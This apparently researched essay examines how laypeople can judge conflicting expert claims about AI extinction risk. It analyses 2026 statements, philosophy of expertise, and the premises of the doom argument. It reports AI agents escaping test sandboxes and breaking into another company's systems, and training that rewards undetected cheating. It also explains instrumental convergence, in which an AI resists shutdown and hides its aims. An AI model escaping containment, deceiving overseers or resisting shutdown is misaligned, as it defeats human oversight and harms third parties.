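# Expert Certainty About the Dangers of AI, and How to Judge Claims to Expertise on It

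## Confident claims about hostile machines and the problem of judging them

For years, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued about whether machines more capable than people could end human life or take control of the future from humans. The argument mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, so outsiders have little to observe and have to rely on scientists and company heads who contradict each other, many of whom sound completely confident.

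The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) gives a fuller version of his statement, in which he added that present chatbots pose a low extinction risk and that he is worried about superintelligence. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning,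 told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

Others gave higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave roughly even odds that superintelligence kills everyone, according to Glavred's Russian-language article *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. Nate Soares, president of the Berkeley nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had published a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI made with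 present methods would kill everyone.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took the opposite view. In a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September, he said of the year 2030, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, was similarly dismissive on 1 October in a Fortune interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline combines two remarks. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about a recent series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Combining them does little harm because both are dismissive, but elsewhere the same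 practice has changed the content of a claim.

### Different outcomes, dates and conditions

The probabilities in these statements range from zero to near certainty, but several of the statements are compatible because the speakers were talking about different events.

Warnings about AI can refer to different outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. Catastrophe is mass harm short of extinction, but the word means little without a threshold. One forecasting study, described in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), used events that kill at least a tenth of the population. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, obscures these differences, and people often state it with no date or definition.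 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some users of the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which does not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Elon Musk's remark in July that humans will lose control in about ten years, which Financial Express relays, concerns disempowerment. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, separates loss of control from extinction. He expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment, but says only that "most people could die" if that happens, which is a less certain claim and falls short of extinction.

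Dates matter as much. Huang spoke of 2030 and Hubinger of a decade that ends in September 2036, so both can be right if the danger lies in the years between. (A sub-headline in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* includes the question "What about by 2031?") The Irish Times wrote of a more than 10% chance that all humans die by the next football World Cup, which falls in 2030, and attributed the forecast to a whistleblower at Anthropic. This combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. If the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and each year carries the same chance, the chance of it happening before the end of 2030, a little over four years away at the time, is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. Hubinger's worry is a kind of system that does not exist yet, so the early years should carry less than an even share of the risk, and the equivalent of his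 figure would be lower still.

If one person's estimates are consistent, an outcome cannot be less likely over a longer period than over a shorter one within it, and a broad outcome cannot be less likely than a narrower one it includes. Hinton has given a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that in August he gave 10–20% for extinction over 30 years, and in September NDTV Profit reported 10–20% for "catastrophic harm", with no period given. These estimates are consistent, but their similarity suggests that Hinton gives much the same number whatever the question, and he himself calls it a gut feeling.

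Huang's statements pass the same test but differ in strength. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that in July he dismissed the idea that AI will be the end of humanity as "complete nonsense", without giving a date. eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* quotes him calling an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" on an earlier podcast, which allows some chance of one. His claim about 2030 is compatible with Hubinger's forecast, but "complete nonsense" contradicts it.

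Conditions are the easiest part to lose in a headline. Write B for the event that someone builds superintelligence with present methods within ten years, and D for extinction within the same ten years as a result. Then

P(D) = P(B) × P(D | B),

where P(D | B) is the probability of D on the assumption that B happens. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that extinction follows almost certainly once such a system exists, which puts P(D | B) near 1 if the consequences come quickly. The title gives no value for P(B). A person who accepts their claim in full, but thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone builds the thing within the decade, arrives at 10%, the figure that Hinton found not unreasonable. Soares's own figure of over 50% has no condition attached, and it commits him to thinking that superintelligence within the decade is more likely than not. He also told an interviewer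 that extinction is not inevitable, as Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’* reports. The two remarks are consistent, since he wants governments to prevent B.

Real disagreement remains after this sorting. Soares and Hinton give very different probabilities for the same outcome over the same decade. LeCun, who is not worried at all, disagrees with both. Irving's figure is similar to Soares's but has no firm end date. He thinks the outcome depends mostly on what people do over the next several to ten years, but he does not say the deaths would come by then.

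The percentages these people give are degrees of belief, which express how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). They are not based on observed frequencies, since there are no data on how often civilisations survive superintelligence. Irving has been unusually open about how he reached his figure. After years of thought he had settled on a range of 10–90% and did not trust himself to be more exact, so he decided that the honest course was to give the middle. His 50% therefore reflects how little he thinks anyone knows, unlike the 50% for a coin toss, which is based on a long record of tosses.

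The usual check on degrees of belief is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so a single forecast of extinction cannot show it, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she has written that AI forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless". But some of the forecasts differ because people are answering different questions, and that difference isn't evidence that they are clueless about any one of them.

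### Hostility and indifference

The people who expect disaster from AI mostly do not assume that it will hate humans. Soares's concern, as IBTimes UK summarises it, is that a highly capable system pursuing some objective could treat humans as obstacles if they tried to restrict its resources, change its goals or switch it off. Similarly, a company that dams a river for electricity drowns the animals in the valley because it gives them no weight, not because it bears them ill will. Much expert reassurance is instead about the kind of machine usually shown in films, which hates people or wants to rule them, and that reassurance may well be sound as far as it goes.

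Hostility and indifference can each lead to the same harm, so ruling out one does not rule out the other. In July, in the summer's worst incident, OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. If he is right, the episode was not a rebellion, but it was still a small case of harm by indifference, because the agents damaged a third party while doing what people asked. LeCun also claimed that the sandboxes were badly designed and that such incidents are "totally preventable". This claim, unlike the first, bears on the danger of indifference, because it concerns whether people can keep a capable system contained.

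None of this makes the indifferent machine likely. It would still need goals and the means to pursue them against resistance, and people would have to fail to prevent it.

### Five questions inside one claim

The claim that AI will destroy or overpower humanity through its own actions breaks down into five questions:

1. Will anyone build such systems?
2. Will the systems pursue goals of their own?
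3. Will those goals conflict with human interests?
4. Could the systems prevail in a conflict?
5. Will people fail to stop them?

Disaster by this route requires a yes to every question, so a single firm no rules it out, as long as it applies to future systems as well as present ones. The list leaves out deliberate misuse, in which people use AI as a weapon. Some speakers include misuse in their p(doom), which is another reason to ask what a figure covers.

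A listener can use the list to check how much of the claim a remark covers. Hinton told the BBC that AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design viruses, carry out cyberattacks, and find countless other ways to "get rid of us if it wanted to". These examples concern whether AI could win, while "if it wanted to" leaves its goals open. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence concerns the goals and has little bearing on whether such a system could win. Huang treats safety as an engineering problem, which amounts to predicting that people will manage to stop a hostile system.

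LeCun gave two different answers in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity. Hubinger would agree, and this is also the assessment in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, who is among the alarmed. LeCun also said that a dominating machine cannot appear suddenly, because AI advances gradually and in many fields at once. The alarmed disagree with this second answer, which concerns future systems.

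### Goldman's problem

Even after a listener has separated the outcomes, dates, conditions and questions, eminent people will still give opposite answers to the same question. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/two-expert problem. He asked whether a layperson can justifiably treat one of two supposed experts as more credible than the other on the question at hand, and if so, on what basis. Unlike a scientist, who can judge a colleague by what she knows herself, Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or none he trusts enough to use. He is like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees.

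Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, far more than most people do, and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and the state of opinion thoroughly but may still be wrong on the main question. Outsiders can check only for this weaker kind of expertise on AI and extinction, because nobody yet knows which answers to the main question are true.

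The novice has five possible sources of evidence, on Goldman's account:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other;
- the appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Arguments can help a listener in two ways. In what Goldman calls direct justification, the listener comes to have good reason to believe the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, so he accepts the conclusion on its merits. This is often impossible because many premises are esoteric, meaning that people without the training cannot tell whether they are true. Indirect justification doesn't require the listener to judge the premises. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while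 her own evidence goes unanswered. The listener cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that she knows the subject better, which gives him some reason to trust her conclusion. Goldman warns that quick and fluent replies are a poor sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses produce them too.

The public exchanges of autumn 2026 contain little that would count as answering an opponent's argument. LeCun called Amodei "deluded", Huang suspected his opponents of "ulterior reasons", and Hinton answered Huang partly by pointing to Nvidia's chip sales. Motives belong under interests and biases, since exposing one doesn't rebut an argument. Soares's podcast interview has a better example. His host, Nicholas Thompson, raised the shortcomings of today's best systems, and Soares answered that horses could have listed everything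 the first cars couldn't do. Anyone who hears the same shortcomings cited elsewhere, as LeCun cited them in Seoul, can ask whether the speaker has addressed Soares's answer. LeCun attempts to address it with his point about gradual progress.

Credentials do not settle the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned and LeCun is not. Counting more experts on each side also has problems, especially when they have taken their opinions from one another.

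Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because esoteric statements can later become ones that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Even a novice can therefore recognise the expertise of someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly. Huang's claim will become checkable in this way on 1 January 2031, but its success would prove little. Someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then would have given survival a 90% chance, so survival would raise the odds in favour of Huang's judgement over theirs by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

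An older set of assurances shows how easily a novice can misread agreement and credentials. In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, published in Fortune, Sherman (2015) presented five people who, he wrote, considered the worries overblown. Three of them addressed the danger. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of a machine-intelligence company, said, "There is no existential threat." He was speaking of machines built on the principles of the brain's neocortex, and of "the coming decades". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research did not believe that people would lose control of AI, because they would be "very proactive" in how they used it. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called it unrealistic to predict "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us", which answers the fear of hostile machines but not of indifferent ones. Human survival since 2015 is consistent with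 all three claims but hardly tests them, though the Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against Horvitz's premise that people would use AI carefully.

The other two addressed different questions. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that commentators exaggerate how far machines will replace human labour. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, discussed who bears responsibility when people delegate decisions to a military drone. A reader in 2015 who counted all five distinguished people as rejecting the danger of extinction would have included two who did not mention it in the remarks Sherman printed.

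## Which fields of knowledge bear on which part of the question

Autor and Johnson each kept to a subject they had studied. Many people who now predict extinction, or rule it out, go well beyond the subjects they have studied, because the claim depends on computing, biology, politics and several other fields. Knowing that a speaker is an expert therefore helps little without knowing which of the five questions the expertise covers.

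### What specialists know about each question

Machine-learning researchers, who build and study programs that learn from data, know most about the first question, whether anyone will build superintelligence. They can measure what present systems do and how performance has risen with computing power and data, but they cannot tell from those measurements whether the rise will continue as far as superintelligence. Much depends on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI gets better at creating better AI. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sees "a lot of uncertainty about how feasible the recursive feedback loop is", according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI*.

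Economists can study whether companies will keep paying for the chips and electricity, and historians know how long earlier inventions took to spread. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers on disputes over environmental risk, argues that forecasts of doom ignore the practical friction that slows technologies. This objection is stronger against predictions that AI will soon run everything than it is on the first question, since a single laboratory would be enough to build such a system.

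Alignment researchers work on the second question, whether the systems will pursue goals of their own. They give a system tasks in which it could cheat or deceive, record what it does, and examine the computations inside it. Yoshua Bengio suspects that companies are partly hiding the problem, because their training may reward systems that cheat without getting caught. Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026) reports this from his 11 September blog post. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a system's goals.

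Security specialists can establish how AI agents got out of a test environment, but that does not explain why the agents tried. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blamed weak containers (the software walls around a test) for the summer's incidents and denied that the systems have an inner drive towards autonomy. Investigators can check his claim about the containers, but weak containers are not evidence for his claim about the systems' goals. Decision theorists and philosophers can work out what an agent with given goals would have reason to do, such as resist being switched off, but only experiments can show whether training produces agents of that kind.

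The third question, whether the systems' goals will conflict with human interests, also belongs largely to alignment researchers and philosophers. The researchers can test whether a system follows its instructions, and philosophers can ask whose interests those instructions should serve, given that people disagree. Christiano's September statement, quoted by Axios, illustrates the limits of alignment research. He was firm about the loss of control, his own subject, and more tentative about the deaths that might follow, which depend on weapons, disease and politics.

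Whether AI could prevail in a conflict depends on the means it would use. For cyberattacks, the relevant experts are computer security specialists, who know a great deal about breaking into systems and defending them but much less about the largest possible losses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt the extinction arguments, write in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that security specialists, unlike specialists in pandemics and finance, have no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. They add that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. A security expert can therefore know that an attack would succeed without having a tested estimate of how many people it would kill.

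Political scientists and historians can help with the last question, whether people will fail to stop such a system, by studying how governments responded to earlier warnings. Pandemics and nuclear command are imperfect precedents, because neither involves an opponent cleverer than the people in charge. The record on pandemics is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor count at least 11 high-level panels since the influenza pandemic of 2009, and governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Nuclear command is more encouraging. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart notes in *Войната за бъдещето на AI започна* that strict procedures, repeated confirmation and a human decision stand between a computer's advice and a launch, but it warns that people could gradually hand over too much of that work.

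Forecasters, unlike the others, have a method they can apply to any of the five questions. They split a question into parts, look for comparable past cases and combine estimates. Their accuracy on ordinary questions is documented, but superintelligence has no comparable past case.

| Field | Questions | What its specialists can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1, partly 2 | What present systems do; how performance has grown with computing power and data | Whether the growth will reach superintelligence; who would win a conflict |
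| Alignment research | 2, 3 | Whether present systems deceive, cheat or depart from instructions | The goals of systems that nobody has built |
| Decision theory and philosophy | 2, 3 | What an agent with given goals has reason to do; what counts as a human interest | Whether training produces such agents |
| Computer security | 4, 5 | How attackers get in, how agents get out, how to contain them | How many people the worst attack would kill |
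| Biology and public health | 4, 5 | How pathogens spread and kill; how well countermeasures work | What a far more capable designer could make, or would want to make |
| Economics and history of technology | 1, 5 | Who pays for AI; how fast earlier technologies spread | Whether one laboratory will succeed |
| Political science | 1, 5 | How governments and rivals handled earlier dangers | How they would act against an opponent cleverer than themselves |
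| Forecasting | All | How to split a question and combine estimates | How often an unprecedented event happens |

### Contributory and interactional expertise

A speaker can be competent in a field without working in it. In *Rethinking Expertise*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of competence. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as designing and running experiments that add to what virologists know. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work, follow its disputes and see why a proposal is naive, without being able to do the work itself. People acquire it by talking with specialists over a long time, and reading papers alone is not enough. Collins had spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and most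 of the specialists who compared the answers could not tell which person was the physicist.

Nobody could have contributory expertise in all eight fields in the table, but a person who argues about whether AI will cause extinction might have it in one or two and interactional expertise in the rest. A listener can ask the machine-learning researcher, for example, which biologists they have discussed the virus with and what those biologists objected to.

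Someone who judges a field's questions with neither kind of expertise in it is committing what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, defines trespassers more strictly, as experts who settle a question in another field by their own assessment of the evidence. Under this definition, experts who accept the specialists' answer or only ask them questions are not trespassing. Trespassers are sometimes right. Their skills may carry over, as Ballantyne allows, or the field itself may be corrupt. But Levy holds that they are typically far less reliable than the specialists and often lack the knowledge to notice it.

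### An engineered virus

One route to extinction that AI researchers often mention is a virus designed by AI. Hinton brought it up with the BBC, and Bengio told The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* that he feared a kind of super-coronavirus made to eliminate humanity. Imagine a machine-learning researcher who predicts extinction by this route. The prediction requires that

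1. someone builds an AI system capable of designing new pathogens;
2. the system has a goal that leads it to try to kill everyone;
3. a virus can exist that reaches nearly everybody and kills nearly everybody it reaches;
4. the system gets the virus made and released, with or without human help;
5. quarantine, vaccines, treatment and distance fail to save even scattered groups.

The researcher's own field covers the first step, and alignment research covers the second. Call these two together M, and call the remaining three V. Then

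P(extinction by virus) = P(M) × P(V | M).

Suppose, for illustration, that the researcher puts P(M) at 0.9. The result is then 0.9% if P(V | M) is 0.01 and 45% if it is 0.5. Nearly all of the difference between a small risk and a large one comes from biology and public health, where the researcher has to rely on other people.

Specialists in those fields have studied severe pandemics but not extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report in which a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen killing 50 to 80 million people. Eighty million was about 1% of the world's population at the time. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined whether pathogens, nuclear weapons or geoengineering (deliberate manipulation of the climate) could cause human extinction. They could not rule out extinction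 by any of the three, but found that each would require human action and that even then an actor "would need to overcome significant constraints". The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, who says that extinction predictions are "better understood as prophecies" than as expert forecasts, because each rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test.

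The researcher can reply that a superintelligence would by definition be better at virology than any virologist, so what human specialists find difficult is weak evidence of what it could do. This argument has some force for the fourth step, where skill and persuasion matter, and it weakens any reassurance based on past outbreaks. It has less force for the third step, because whether any virus can be so contagious and so lethal at once depends on how viruses and human bodies work, and a cleverer designer cannot make a virus that biology does not permit. A biologist may not know the answer either, but is better placed than the researcher to say what it depends on.

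Biosecurity specialists also worry about people misusing AI, a separate danger from a hostile or indifferent machine. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott said he lies awake over the return of smallpox, because the barriers to biological weapons have historically been information and knowledge, which AI could supply. Standart reports a more cautious view, that AI would mainly help people who already have the knowledge, the laboratory and the intention, so fewer people could carry out such an attack. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected, so its return would be a catastrophe, but Alstott's fear does not by itself support a forecast of extinction.

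### What people inside the laboratories know

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made a complaint of this kind in September 2026, after Coxon resigned. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, paraphrases him as saying that most of the insiders who expect doom know very little about the areas from which they imagine extinction will come. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but called Coxon's account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic "disconcerting (and plausible)".

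The complaint mainly affects the fourth question, whether AI could prevail, and to a lesser extent the fifth, since biologists and public-health officials know more than programmers do about stopping an outbreak. It does not affect what insiders say about the systems themselves. Marcus's "most" allows for exceptions such as Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now writes about AI in nuclear operations.

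Bengio defended the insiders in the same week. He said that scientists at the leading laboratories usually notice risks months before the public gets a model, and that society needs to hear from them. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that the laboratories use unreleased models weeks ahead of the public and see early training data on future models months ahead. This advantage bears on the first question because insiders know sooner how fast the systems are improving, and on the second because they are the first to see a new model deceive its testers.

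The advantage is real but short. If it is three months, it covers one fortieth of the decade in Hubinger's forecast. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, denied that insiders have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become", or that they can say how society will adapt. The denial about machines may go too far, since someone who has watched several generations of models improve from the inside has some evidence about the next one. The denial about society, which concerns the fifth question, is harder to dispute.

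Marcus and Bengio can both be right, because they are addressing different questions. News coverage often misses this distinction. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists, assuming that the people who make the technology must know best, have hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims come from. Builders know a good deal about what they have built, but they have no comparable advantage in understanding viruses or governments.

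People who offer reassurance go outside their fields too. When LeCun called the break-outs "totally preventable", he was judging computer security, but he is known for his work in machine learning. The writers in Breakthrough Journal disclaim any special knowledge of AI or computer science, but they still answer the second question, saying that they see little evidence of agents acting of their own volition.

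### How the feared outcome changes with the field

In November 2026 the magazine WIRED published the worries of specialists from several fields. Most of them thought that safeguards were falling behind the technology, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, but they feared very different things:

- Khlaaf feared catastrophic failures if operators let unreliable AI models help run nuclear systems;
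- Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, feared that tools for planning experiments would cut the time and expertise needed to develop dangerous pathogens;
- Kapoor expected attackers to have a temporary advantage over defenders in cybersecurity;
- Natalie Foster, co-founder of the Economic Security Project, feared that new jobs would come without existing social protections;
- John DeNero, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a generation of students would fail to master basic academic knowledge;
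- Bengio feared the concentration of power, as companies and the United States and China compete for dominance.

Except for Bengio, each speaker fears something close to their own work. The fears of RAND's experts varied in a similar way in 2024. Alstott worried about smallpox, Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow erosion of institutions, and Jonathan Welburn described a collapse that begins with extreme concentration of wealth, though he did not expect the collapse to be permanent.

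This pattern has two explanations, and both are probably partly true. Specialists know their own field's weak points, so what they say about those deserves attention. They also think about their field all day and may overrate its importance. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the second criticism of AI researchers in a keynote at one of their conferences. She told them that they kept discussing "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and neglected nearer harms such as chatbot addiction. Her own training as a sociologist may also make her more likely to notice addiction.

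In Mediafax's summary, Khlaaf is the only one of WIRED's specialists who addresses extinction directly, and she objects that people often discuss it without quantified evidence. The specialists' answers therefore can't be counted as votes on extinction. DeNero's silence on extinction is not evidence about how probable it is. Bengio's answer in WIRED does not replace his earlier one about an engineered pathogen, because a person can fear both, and a race for dominance is one reason people might fail to stop a dangerous system.

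### Whether anyone is an expert on the whole question

Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, writes in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that expertise always belongs to a particular domain. He defines experts as people who have more evidence about their domain than most people, reason better from it, and on that basis are competent enough in absolute terms. The third condition matters because a person can be ahead of everyone else and still not know enough. Grundmann's example is Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who judged personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert on personality, because nobody can competently assess it that way.

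People such as Soares, Irving and Christiano, who have spent years on the dangers of advanced AI, very likely meet the first two conditions for the question of extinction as a whole. They know more of the relevant arguments and experiments than nearly anyone else. Whether they meet the third is unknown, since no one has a record of correct answers to questions of this kind. The same is true of their most prominent critics. It would be unfair to compare those who are alarmed with Gall, whose method failed, because their method has not been tested.

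Expertise on AI extinction is hard to find partly because the question spans many fields, and partly because no common body of results connects the virologist's work to the alignment researcher's. Climate science also draws on physics and many other disciplines, but it has recognised experts, who share measurements and can compare their models with the temperatures that follow. For now, a listener can at most find someone with expertise on some of the five questions and a fair grasp of what specialists think about the others.

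Levy would doubt that the listener can find even that. His case against Goldman covers all expert disputes, including those within a single field. Goldman hoped that a novice could use outward signs to choose the better expert without judging the subject itself. Levy replies that reading the signs correctly already takes expertise. For example, agreement among experts counts only if they formed their opinions independently enough. But scientists rightly rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Interests are just as hard to assess, because each side accuses the other of having them. So a novice who picks a winner is making a judgement that requires training he lacks, and Levy considers this at least as unreliable as an expert's trespassing. He argues that people actually use Goldman's signs to extend the trust they already have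 in a university or a newspaper to the experts it endorses. How well this works depends on whether they trust good sources, and checking credentials more carefully will not help those who trust bad ones. He wants philosophers to give up the novice/expert problem and work on making trustworthy sources easier to recognise.

When a question spans several fields, experts also dispute whose expertise counts. Levy's example is the Covid lockdowns, where it was unclear whether epidemiologists should take precedence over economists or political scientists. It can also be hard to tell whether someone is trespassing on another field. William Happer, who denies that humans cause climate change, is a physicist, but that alone does not make him an outsider, because climate science needs physicists. If Levy is right, a listener who discounts Hinton's views on viruses because Hinton is a computer scientist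 is also trespassing.

The best reply is that the listener need not decide which expert is right. Levy concedes that judging between answers may take less expertise than producing one, partly because a novice can build on whatever the rival experts agree about. It takes even less expertise to notice that a speaker has given no evidence for a step in an argument. A listener who hears a confident forecast of extinction by virus, but hears nothing from anyone who studies viruses, can become less confident in the forecast without deciding that it is false. The listener can do the same when a speaker confidently says that people will stop a dangerous system but doesn't discuss how governments behave.

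Splitting the question also lets a listener make more use of the trust that Levy allows him. Someone who already has good reason to trust epidemiologists about pandemics can rely on them for that part of the claim, whatever he thinks of Hinton and LeCun. This works where a field has a settled body of specialists. The second and third questions concern the goals of systems that do not exist yet. Even the specialists disagree about what their experiments imply for those questions, and Levy's pessimism is hard to answer there. A listener can still check whether a speaker's reasons would support the conclusion if they were true.

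## Testing the arguments for certain disaster and certain safety

To make that check, a listener has to write out the argument, including the premises the speaker left unstated. Confident speakers usually give a conclusion and one or two reasons for it, and the premises they leave out are often the doubtful ones. The listener can then separate the established premises, which informed people accept whatever their answer to the main question, from the disputed ones. The certainty of the conclusion usually depends on one or two of the disputed premises. If one of those is only probably true, the conclusion is no longer certain either, however solid the other premises are.

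### Six premises for disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares give the most confident argument for extinction. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they reduce it to a few steps. Researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human, and at some point they will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little ability to choose the future that such AI steers towards, and most of the possible futures are bad. In 2016 Yudkowsky had put a different list to the economist Bryan Caplan, who answered it point by point on the website Econlib. That list includes two theses about goals and a claim about speed. Together the two versions give this argument:

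1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. A system can combine high intelligence with nearly any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Nearly any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and prevent interference (instrumental convergence).
4. Present training methods do not reliably give a system the goals that its makers intend.
5. Of the goals it might have instead, almost none lead to a future with people in it.
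6. The system becomes so capable that people cannot correct or stop it.

The book's title states the first premise as a condition, so people can doubt that anyone will build such a system without disagreeing with the title's claim. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". That may be a reason to expect no disaster soon, but it does not settle what would happen if somebody did build one, which the other five premises address.

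### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and the same skill can serve different goals, just as a chemist who can design a medicine could also design a poison.

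Anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to think that intelligence brings good goals with it, perhaps because a mind that understands morality well enough will be motivated to act on it. Few people on either side of the argument about AI rely on that. Caplan found parts of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The thesis is therefore about as well established as any premise here, but it proves very little, because it is a claim about what is possible and would still be true if every AI ever built were kind.

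Instrumental convergence is another reason to expect trouble. Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. To make more paperclips, it would also try to improve itself, gain control of resources, persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning. Caplan agreed with this premise without further comment.

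A small calculation shows why the idea is persuasive and what it assumes. Suppose an AI can end up in one of n + 1 outcomes. In one of them somebody has switched it off, and the other n are open to it only if it keeps running. If chance alone fixes its goal, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, then

P(it prefers to keep running) = n / (n + 1).

With nine other outcomes this is 90%, and with 999 it is 99.9%. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in a 2021 paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their theorems concern idealised agents that always choose the best action for their goal, and they describe tendencies across many possible goals. Training doesn't produce agents that choose perfectly or have random goals, so the theorems support convergence in the ideal case, but whether it holds for real systems is still open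 to dispute.

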